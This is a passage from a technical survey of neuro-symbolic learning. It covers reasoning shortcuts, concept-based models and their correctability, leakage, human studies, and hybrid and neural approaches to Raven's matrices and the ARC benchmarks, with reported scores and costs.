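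When shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are unreliable. A method called BEARS trains an ensemble of 5 to 10 concept classifiers to disagree about concepts while all still giving correct answers. In the driving example, one classifier might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while both agree about green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. People can then focus on labelling the uncertain concepts. An ordinary hybrid tends to be confident about its wrong concepts too, so it gives little guidance about which ones to label.

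### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes have given some of the best results with few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers z, which we can picture as a point in space. The prototype for a concept c is the average m_c of the points for its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows c depends on how close its point is to each prototype:

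P(c | image) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_k‖²), summed over all competing concepts k

For instance, if the squared distance to the prototype for "4" is 1 and to the prototype for "9" is 3, and the other prototypes are far away, the probability of "4" is 0.88. Training still adjusts the network to satisfy the rules, but each correction also depends on how similar the image is to the labelled examples.

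The researchers compared this method with ordinary DeepProbLog and with a version that was first trained on the labelled examples. For the first two tasks, this initial training also included more than 150 altered copies of the examples. The table gives the F1 score for concepts, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most instances of a concept and rarely assigns it wrongly.

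| Task | Labelled examples | DeepProbLog | With practice on the examples | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | one per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | one per concept | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, using ten labelled images as prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 4% to 96%. Prototypes had a similar effect on semantic loss and logic tensor networks, raising their scores to 98% and 95%. Used alone, reconstruction, an entropy bonus or labels for every 4 and 9 left DeepProbLog at 7% or less. Combining the entropy bonus with these labels worked as well as prototypes for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks, but it required far more labels and raised the score of semantic loss only to 31%.

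On Kand-Logic, training on the labelled examples worked almost as well as prototypes, so most of the gain there came from having labels at all. It also mattered that every concept had a labelled example. DeepProbLog's score with prototypes dropped from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The driving results are much weaker. Even with 2,646 labels, covering 21 concepts in each of 126 images, the score reached 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Prototypes did cut the merging of concepts by more than half. The method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together and apart from other images. This is plausible for a handwritten 4, but less so for a reason to stop, which may occupy a small part of a busy street scene.

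Andolfi and Giunchiglia also varied the amount of training data with answers but no concept labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, systems with prototypes learned stable and accurate concepts as these data increased. Systems with ordinary classifiers had the same labelled examples but were unstable and depended heavily on their starting weights. On BDD-OIA, the ordinary system's concepts became much worse as these data increased.

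The worked example with a 0 and a 1 suggests why. The addition rule derives approximate labels from the classifier's current guesses, so it can strengthen a wrong guess as easily as a correct one. A few labelled examples make the early guesses mostly right, and the classifier can then use the rule to learn about the digits from thousands of sums.

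## Correcting a model through its concepts

Ten labelled images were enough to correct the digit classifier's concepts, but someone first had to know that the concepts were wrong. Advocates of hybrids expect the system's own steps to reveal such mistakes and to give people a way to fix them. This expectation combines three properties that all go by the name of interpretability:

- **Faithfulness:** the displayed steps really produced the answer.
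- **Error detection:** people who see the steps can predict the system's answers or notice when they are wrong.
- **Correctability:** people can improve the system by changing its concepts or giving feedback on them.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program with ten thousand steps may be perfectly faithful but too long for anyone to find a mistake by reading it.

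### Steps that produce the answer

We can test faithfulness by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes designing models to allow this, with several readable intermediate values that later computation depends on. For example, if a customer-service system computes a refund, a person could check the amount and lower it before the system pays.

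Hybrids with an executor pass this test for their symbolic part, but those trained with semantic loss fail it because they don't use their rules when they answer. Marra and colleagues point out that even a faithful record of the symbolic steps does not explain how the network produced its symbols. Researchers need other tools for that, such as tracing which circuits inside the network are active.

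*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes an error that this limit can hide. In a hybrid that classifies pictures of leaves, the network reported features that did not appear to be in the picture, and the program then derived the correct class from them. The paper calls this symbol hallucination, and it resembles the reasoning shortcuts in digit addition. The displayed steps did produce the answer, but they described the leaf incorrectly.

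### A class that was always grey

Most explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which mark the regions that most influenced the answer. They are of little use when the right and wrong features are in the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with images of handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training. An ordinary image network scored 100% on the training images but 23% on test images with different colours. The heat map for a misread 0 correctly marked the digit, but it could not show that the network was using the digit's colour instead of its shape.

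They then built CLEVR-Hans, a set of CLEVR pictures sorted into classes, to test whether people could correct such a mistake through concepts. The smaller version has three classes with 3,000 training pictures each.

| Class | Rule | Misleading feature in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
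| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

The validation pictures have the same misleading features, but in the test pictures the cube can be any colour and the sphere can be rubber. A system that scores much higher on validation than on test is therefore relying on the misleading features.

Stammer and colleagues used a system with two networks. The first, trained on labelled CLEVR objects, turns a picture into a table with one row per object, listing its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second predicts a class from the table. The table is symbolic, but the classification rule is hidden in the second network, so there is no program to display.

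The system therefore has to estimate which table entries mattered, using a method called integrated gradients. For a table z and a class score g, the importance of entry j is

z_j · ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂z_j dα

The method starts from an empty table (α = 0), gradually scales the entries up to their real values (α = 1), and averages how strongly the score responds to entry j along the way. Suppose the score for class 1 were "cube" times "grey", with both entries equal to 1. The response to each entry is then the current value of the other, α, which averages 0.5, so each entry gets an importance of 0.5. A person would see that "grey" counts as much as "cube". These importance values are weaker evidence of faithfulness than an executed program, because they summarise the network's behaviour instead of recording its steps.

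### Feedback on attributes and feedback on regions

To correct the system, Stammer and colleagues marked the table entries that ought to matter. For class 1, these are the size and shape of the large cube and of the large cylinder. They then continued to train for correct classes but added the penalty

λ · Σ (A_j − e_j)²

where A_j is 1 if entry j should matter and 0 if not, e_j is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, they gave an ordinary image network the outlines of the relevant objects and penalised differences between these outlines and its heat map. A computer simulated the person giving feedback in both cases.

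| System | Three classes, validation (%) | Three classes, test (%) | Seven classes, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, feedback on regions | 99.7 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Concept-based system | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Concept-based system, feedback on attributes | 100.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 |

With three classes, feedback on attributes raised test accuracy by almost ten points, while feedback on regions raised it by less than one. By outlining a region, a user can direct the network to the large cube but cannot tell it to ignore the cube's colour. With seven classes, however, feedback on regions raised accuracy slightly more (4.8 points against 4.0), so the large advantage of attribute feedback in the three-class test may not carry over to other tasks. The concept-based system was also more accurate than the image network before any feedback, but it had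 the benefit of labelled objects.

The simulated person knew the complete rule for every class. Anyone who knew the rules and had a table of objects could write a short program instead of training a classifier. Most of the remaining errors came from the table, since accuracy was nearly perfect when the researchers supplied a correct one.

A more realistic form of feedback is a single instruction that applies to every picture, such as never to use the colour grey. The penalty then grows as the system's answers become more sensitive to "grey" entries. This rule raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to 83%. Results varied by several points between training runs, but the averages suggest that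 correcting one class made the system considerably less accurate on the others.

### Concept bottleneck models

CLEVR-Hans tests corrections made during training. People can also correct individual answers after training, if the system first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn almost any image network into such a system by resizing one layer to have one value per concept and training these values to match human-provided labels. The later layers receive only these values, hence the name "bottleneck". The step from concepts to answer is usually another learned network or a weighted sum, so most concept bottleneck models have named concepts but no program.

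Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On X-rays, the bottleneck models' typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On birds, they misidentified 20% to 24% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

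On the X-rays, one bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network. But each image came with ten concept labels as well as the grade, so the model used nearly three times as many labels. Needing fewer images is still useful in medicine, where another X-ray may cost much more than asking a doctor to note a few more things about an existing one.

The bottleneck models were also more accurate when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds in the test, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training.

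Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Replacing just two of the ten concepts reduced the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. These gains assume that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake, so the researchers call the bird results optimistic.

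How well corrections work depends on the training method. The most correctable models learned to predict the answer from the true concepts, so corrected values resembled their training inputs. They were slightly less accurate when nobody corrected them. In another version, training gave little weight to the concept labels compared with the final answer, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse.

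### Hidden information in the scores

A likely reason for such failures is leakage, where a concept's score carries information that does not belong to the concept. A bottleneck model usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, which can encode more than whether the concept is present.

In an invented example, the correct answer is "yes" if concept A or concept B is present. The model scores A at 0.9 when A is present, 0.4 when only B is present, and 0.1 when both are absent. Rounded to 0 or 1, these scores are always right. But the model can answer correctly without using B's score, by answering "yes" whenever A's score is above 0.25. If a person then correctly changes A's score from 0.4 to 0 on a picture that contains only B, the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no", which is wrong.

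Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a task with the same "or" rule. When training gave little weight to the concept labels, the scores for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than they followed the concept itself. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, leakage can occur even when every concept has labels and the model predicts them accurately.

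Researchers had known about the problem since 2021. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, recounts, Mahinpei and colleagues found that continuous scores can let a model use information about other concepts or the answer. Parisini and colleagues define leakage through mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer if

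I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the answer. In other words, the score is a better guide to the answer than the concept itself could be. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people can then no longer read the score as the probability that the concept is present.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a practical test for whether a model's concept scores contain extra information. The test trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it, one using the concepts' true values and the other using the model's scores. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores contain extra information.

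Training the two halves of the model separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes leakage, but this can make the model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. A model that encodes this information in its "tumour grade" score will be more accurate, but a doctor cannot check its reasoning or safely correct the grade.

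### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal and that models should be allowed some leakage, as long as corrections still work. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a leak-free bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values alongside the concepts identified 73.3%, with almost the same accuracy on the concepts. Models like this often ignore corrections. To prevent that, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the model to give the right answer when all the concepts have their true values. Corrections then improved its accuracy.

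The model also seemed to use concepts much as the leak-free one did. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two leak-free models trained from different starting points. But the 26-point gain must come from information that the 22 concepts leave out, so the displayed concepts cannot fully explain those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a leak-free model's concepts are just as incomplete and its answers are worse.

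The added training goal covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, but a person faced with dozens of concepts will check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested the effect of partial correction. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training goal, the models did better once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before the first correction.

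Verghese and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch. A correction changes one concept but leaves the unlabelled values and the other concepts as they were, and the model may never have seen that combination. Their remedy is a second penalty during training:

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

The penalty is zero if the correction helps or makes no difference. It reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Even without the penalty, the increases in error were small on average, and the penalty reduced the largest ones by a further 93%. Harmful corrections were therefore common but usually mild in these tests. However, every correction in them was true, and people who make mistakes could do more damage.

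### Studies with people

In all the experiments so far, a computer simulated the person. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which real people used concept bottleneck models.

In the first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions. The model offered a diagnosis and a list of concepts such as "plaque", with a slider to change each one. The model's diagnosis was right for seven of the ten pictures. The seven doctors who used the sliders averaged 78.6% correct, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also had no comparison group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

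In the second study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. The model suggested moves in 14 of them. Its concepts described features of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Some players had an accurate model (98.9% on test hands) and others a less accurate one (81.3%). The table shows how often players without sliders chose the best move.

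| Model | No concepts shown (%) | Concepts shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6 | 91.0 |
| Less accurate | 78.1 | 81.4 |

Showing the concepts helped by three to six points. The result is only just significant (p = 0.042) on the one-sided test Furby and colleagues used, which tests only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Letting players change the concepts brought no significant gain. Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them, and they did not choose significantly better moves than those who did not use them (p = 0.195). After changing concepts, players agreed with the model more often, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign that some came to trust it too much.

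The doctors, by contrast, agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the pictures where they changed concepts and on 82% of the others. Since the model was right on 70% of the pictures, Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. In that case, the sliders did not cause the difference.

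There is some evidence that people can detect errors this way. When the model had misread the cards, players made about two changes per hand throughout the study, while they changed concepts that were already correct less often as it went on. But misread cards are easy to spot, because anyone can compare the concepts with the picture.

Even where people made the concepts more accurate, the model's answers often did not improve. They stayed about the same in the skin study and got worse with the accurate blackjack model. Only the less accurate blackjack model gave answers that were as good or better. This is a much weaker result than Koh and colleagues obtained with simulated corrections. One reason is that nearly half of the doctors' changes, and about two thirds of the players', were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed these changes as uncertain or exploratory.

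Players' ratings were not a good guide to whether explanations helped. Those who saw the accurate model's concepts rated the quality of the explanations at 0.78 out of 1, the highest average, but those who had the same model and saw no concepts still gave 0.74.

Earlier studies that Furby and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, people edited the concepts in a system that recommends documents, and its accuracy improved by 20% to 47%. In another, people labelled images with a model's help. They were right 73.6% of the time when the predictions were fixed and 72.7% when they could direct the model's attention to parts of the image, and they often agreed with its predictions whether those were right or wrong.

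These studies tested networks with named concepts, not hybrids that run a program, so they don't directly show whether execution traces like the Concept Learner's help people. Few studies have examined people working with hybrids. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) call such collaboration "underexplored" and propose a framework for it, arguing that people and machines need a shared vocabulary of symbols.

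A shared vocabulary may not be enough to make it worthwhile for people and AI systems to work together. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This was more likely in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person. The blackjack study fits this pattern. Even the players who saw the accurate model's concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, while the model scored 98.9% on its own test hands.

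## Visual puzzles with few examples: Raven's matrices and ARC

In most of the cases so far, a system could learn a fixed set of concepts from thousands of examples. Raven's matrices and ARC are two families of visual puzzles that give only a few examples of each rule, and the rule changes from one puzzle to the next. They test whether a hybrid can work out a new rule from very little data.

### How a hybrid solves a Raven's matrix

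A Raven's matrix is a puzzle from intelligence tests, with three rows of three pictures and the last picture missing. The solver must find the rules that the first two rows follow and choose the missing picture from eight candidates. RAVEN, a dataset by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), contains 70,000 computer-generated puzzles. Their pictures show simple objects that vary in number, position, shape, size and colour. Along each row, an attribute can stay the same, change by a fixed step, or end in the sum or difference of the first two values. It can also take the same three values in every row, in a different order each time.

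PrAE is a hybrid that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) described in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. It works in four steps:

1. Neural networks estimate the attributes of the objects in every picture and express them as probabilities.
2. For each attribute, the symbolic part calculates how well each rule fits the first two rows.
3. It applies the best rule to the third row, which gives a description of the missing picture.
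4. It picks the candidate closest to that description.

Suppose the pictures contain 1, 2 and 3 dots in the first row, 2, 4 and 6 in the second, and 3 and 1 in the third. The networks give the 3 in the first row a probability of 0.9 (all probabilities here are invented). In the second row, they give the middle picture a probability of 0.9 for four dots and 0.1 for three, and the last picture 0.8 for six and 0.2 for four. The rule "add the first two numbers" fits both rows with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.648. The rule "add one dot each time" requires 2, 3 and 4 in the second row, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.018. No other rule fits, so the first rule gets 97% of the total probability, and the missing picture should have 3 + 1 = 4 dots.

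PrAE learned to recognise the attributes without any labels for them. But people had specified the attributes and the possible rules, and those rules were the same ones that generated the puzzles.

Checking every combination of values becomes slow for some attributes. A picture with nine places for objects has 511 possible arrangements, so two pictures have 261,121 combinations. Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *A neuro-vector-symbolic architecture for solving Raven's progressive matrices*, avoided the list with a system called NVSA, which represents values as long lists of numbers, or vectors. In a simplified version of the idea, one random vector x stands for the value 1, and xⁿ, which is x combined with itself n times, stands for n. Combining two values then adds them, and this also works when the values are uncertain:

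(Σ pₐ xᵃ) ⊗ (Σ q_b xᵇ) = Σ pₐ q_b xᵃ⁺ᵇ

Here ⊗ is the combining operation, pₐ is the probability that the first value is a, and q_b is the probability that the second is b. One operation on two vectors therefore gives the probabilities of all the sums. NVSA solved 87.7% of RAVEN's puzzles, and its reasoning was about a hundred times faster than purely symbolic search.

### Answers that gave themselves away

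End-to-end networks had also reached high scores on RAVEN, but the dataset had a flaw. Its generator made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the correct answer was a large black triangle, the wrong candidates might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most candidates are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute.

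Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* by training networks on the eight candidate answers without the question. One network still chose correctly more than 90% of the time. In their corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, the generator changes one attribute of the correct answer to get a second candidate, then changes another attribute of both to get four, and a third attribute of all four to get eight. Each changed attribute now has two equally common values, and networks that see only the candidates do little better than guessing.

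High scores on the original RAVEN are therefore weak evidence that a network can reason. NVSA's score did not depend on the flaw, since it solved 88.1% of the puzzles in I-RAVEN.

### Larger numbers and uncertain perception

I-RAVEN-X makes the puzzles a harder test of abstraction by lengthening the rows from three pictures to ten and widening the range of attribute values from about 10 to as many as 1,000. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) added simulated perceptual errors. They inserted random attributes irrelevant to the answer and spread the probability of each value over neighbouring values. They compared ARLC, a hybrid that also reasons with vectors, with two language models trained to reason at length before answering.

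| System | I-RAVEN (%) | I-RAVEN-X with uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARLC (hybrid) | 98.6 | 88.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 23.2 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The hybrid lost about 11 points, while o3-mini fell almost to chance, even though it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. The uncertainty probably caused most of that fall. In a follow-up by the same group, reasoning models did better than ordinary language models with longer rows and wider ranges, but still had great difficulty weighing several uncertain values.

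The comparison favours the hybrid in two ways. ARLC's vectors add 400 and 350 by the same operation as 4 and 3, and its calculations normally take probabilities as input, whereas the language models had to handle long lists of probabilities as text, without a calculator. All the systems received attribute values instead of pictures, so the test measured reasoning but not real perception. Both language models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The result is good evidence that built-in arithmetic carries over to larger numbers, but it does not show whether, or by how much, today's models lag behind.

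### The ARC tasks

People designing a system to solve Raven's matrices can list the possible rules in advance. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to prevent that. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that no two tasks have the same rule, but all the rules rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Under the contest rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system may submit two answers for each test grid, and one must match the correct grid exactly.

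The original tasks are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, leaves out puzzles that a computer could solve by trying every possibility, and usually combines two or more rules in one task. People can still solve these tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each one, and at least two solved it.

The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can see the public set. The semi-private set is hidden, but companies may have seen its tasks when ARC Prize, which runs the tests, sent them to the companies' models. ARC Prize uses this set for its own leaderboard and for the live leaderboard on Kaggle, which hosts the contest. Only the private set, which decides the final ranking, has never left the organisers' control.

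Public and private scores are not directly comparable, because developers can adjust a system to tasks they have seen and the two sets may differ in difficulty. One system from 2024 scored 36.5% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 19% on private ones.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

There are two basic ways to solve an ARC task. Induction looks for a program that turns every example input into its output, then runs it on the test grid. Transduction predicts the test output directly, without stating a rule.

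Suppose the only example turns the row "3 0 0" into "0 0 3", where 0 is an empty cell and 3 is green. An induction system might write

`[row[::-1] for row in grid]`

which reverses every row. It can run this program on the example and confirm that it works. A transduction system takes in the example and the test row and writes the new row cell by cell. It has no program to check, but it always has an answer to offer.

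A program can pass the check and still be wrong. "Move the coloured cells to the right-hand end" also turns "3 0 0" into "0 0 3", but for the test row "0 4 0 0", the first program gives "0 0 4 0" and this one gives "0 0 0 4". The Concept Learner also had to avoid such spurious programs, but the problem is worse here because a task has only a few examples to rule them out.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two methods under unusually equal conditions. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model to write Python programs and another to predict grids, using the same artificial puzzles for both. The first copy and the Python interpreter that runs its programs form a hybrid, while the second copy is an end-to-end network.

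To make the puzzles, people wrote 100 seeds, each of which solves one ARC training task. A seed contains a description in English, a program for the rule and a second program that generates suitable input grids. Language models then mixed and altered the seeds to produce 100,000 new puzzles. Later experiments used 160 seeds and up to 400,000 puzzles.

During a test, the induction model wrote many programs for each task and kept those that reproduced all the examples. A combined system tried induction first, and transduction only if no program passed. The table gives the share of tasks solved within two attempts. All rows except the last are for the public validation set of ARC-AGI-1.

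| Version | Induction (%) | Transduction (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| 400,000 puzzles, more computing per task | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Reduced version for Kaggle | 14 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Reduced version, private tasks | 4 | 18 | 19 |

Neither method was clearly better, and they solved different tasks. In the second row, the separate scores add up to 34 points and the combined system reached 26.5, so the two models can have had at most about 7.5% of the tasks in common, less than half of what either solved. To test whether this difference was due to chance, Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starts. Copies tended to solve the same tasks only if they used the same method.

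Induction and transduction had roughly the strengths one would expect. On ConceptARC, where each task tests a single concept, induction did best at counting, and transduction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal than vertical. Programs are exact and easy to combine, but a rule such as "looks mostly horizontal" is awkward to write in Python.

The difference may shrink as the systems improve. By the same calculation, the largest versions could both have solved up to 24% of the tasks, more than half of what each solved. Combining them still scored almost 14 points higher than the better of the two alone.

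Induction also depends heavily on how many programs the system can generate for each task. The largest version wrote 20,000 per task. Kaggle's limits allowed only a few hundred, and with that many, induction solved 4% of the private tasks and added one percentage point to transduction's 18%. Only about 9% of the programs that fit the examples were wrong, and a majority vote would have removed about half of those cases.

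The amount of training data depends on what one counts. Li and colleagues argue that the real data are the 160 seeds, since the computer generated everything else from them. By that measure, the method is very data-efficient, and adding seeds beyond a certain number helped little. But a full count would include the vast amounts of text and code that GPT-4 and Llama had already learned from. The transduction model also had symbolic help, because programs had produced all the grids it learned from.

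### What program search cost

The first successful ARC systems searched through combinations of operations from a hand-made DSL. Later systems used a language model to write the programs. Some of the best-known results appear on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize itself ran the tests in this table, all on semi-private sets.

| System | What it searches through | Test | Score (%) | Total cost |
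|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | thousands of Python programs per task | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0 | $40,000 |
| Berman, December 2024 | Python programs, improved over several generations | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6 | $2,900 |
| Pang, September 2025 | a growing library of Python programs | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0 | $476 |
| Berman, September 2025 | instructions in English | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4 | $3,648 |

Pang's system, which saves useful programs and reuses them in later tasks, cost about $4 per task. Berman's second system, which replaced Python with English, scored three points more but cost about $30 per task. As Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, a language model writes 30 sets of instructions for a task, then revises the best ones up to ten times. The system still searches for an explicit rule and tests it on the examples, but it no longer has an exact executor because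 a language model carries out the instructions.

Systems that write programs can still do poorly on ARC. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes two developers' three months of work on a system that wrote Python for ARC-AGI-2. The system scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120.

NVARC, the winner of the 2025 Kaggle contest, relied on transduction. NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, says they moved the compute-heavy reasoning into preparing artificial puzzles. During the contest, a fairly small model trained briefly on each task's examples and then predicted the output grid. It scored 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task according to *ARC Prize 2025*. That was close to Pang's score on a different set, at a twentieth of the price.

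### Small networks that revise their answers

Some very small networks also did surprisingly well in 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the Llama model that Li and colleagues used. It repeatedly uses the same network to update a draft of the answer grid and a separate set of numbers that serves as working memory. Training compares the draft with the correct grid at several points in this process, so the network learns to improve a poor draft. According to ARC Prize, TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier network with 27 million parameters and a similar approach, scored 2% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

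TRM has no DSL, writes no program and was not trained on internet text. But its repeated updating may not explain its success. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small, ordinary transformer reached 44% on the public tasks, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It was trained on the public training puzzles and the examples in the test tasks, without seeing the test answers.

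CompressARC is an even stricter case, a network that trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data. It searches for the shortest description of that puzzle and scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1. These results count against the claim that learning from few examples requires an explicit symbolic part. They have little bearing on the claim about combining rules, since all these networks did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where tasks usually combine several rules.

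Size and training have since raised that limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on Kaggle's live leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

### AlexNot, symbolic search without a network

The opposite experiment is to remove the neural network. Case and Danger's AlexNot uses only ordinary code. It generates small programs, keeps the better ones, changes them and repeats the process. Hand-written detectors pick out features that people notice easily and guide the search towards promising programs.

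AlexNot ranks programs by how well they compress the examples, weighing each program's errors against its length. A program could reproduce the examples perfectly by storing every output grid, but it would be as long as the grids and useless for the test grid. The program "reverse every row" is much shorter and also works on new grids. A short program that gets one cell wrong can still rank above a long one that gets everything right. The system keeps many candidate programs with different probabilities, and people can read all of them.

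Case and Danger report that AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) in the public set of ARC-AGI-2. Each task took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. NVARC costs $0.20 per task, which would pay for more than 5,000 attempts by AlexNot.

AlexNot's designers call its score "on par" with the top three in the 2025 contest, where the third-placed team scored 12.64%. But the contest scores come from the private set, while AlexNot's comes from tasks its designers could study while choosing its operations and detectors, so its score on the private set could be much lower.

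Combining AlexNot with NVARC, a neural system, is the more informative test because it used hidden tasks. Together they scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03% on the private set in 2025, which suggests a gain of 7.5 points. But if the newer score comes from the live leaderboard, it was measured on the semi-private set, and part of the difference may come from the change of tasks. Some gain is plausible, since Li and colleagues found that program search and direct prediction solve different tasks.

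AlexNot needs no training data in the usual sense, but people built prior knowledge into it through the operations, the detectors and the preference for short programs. Its low price also looks less decisive beside the cheap language models of 2026. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this model scored 61.4% on the semi-private set for $0.04 per task. That is over a thousand times AlexNot's price but still only a few cents, although it excludes the cost of training the model.

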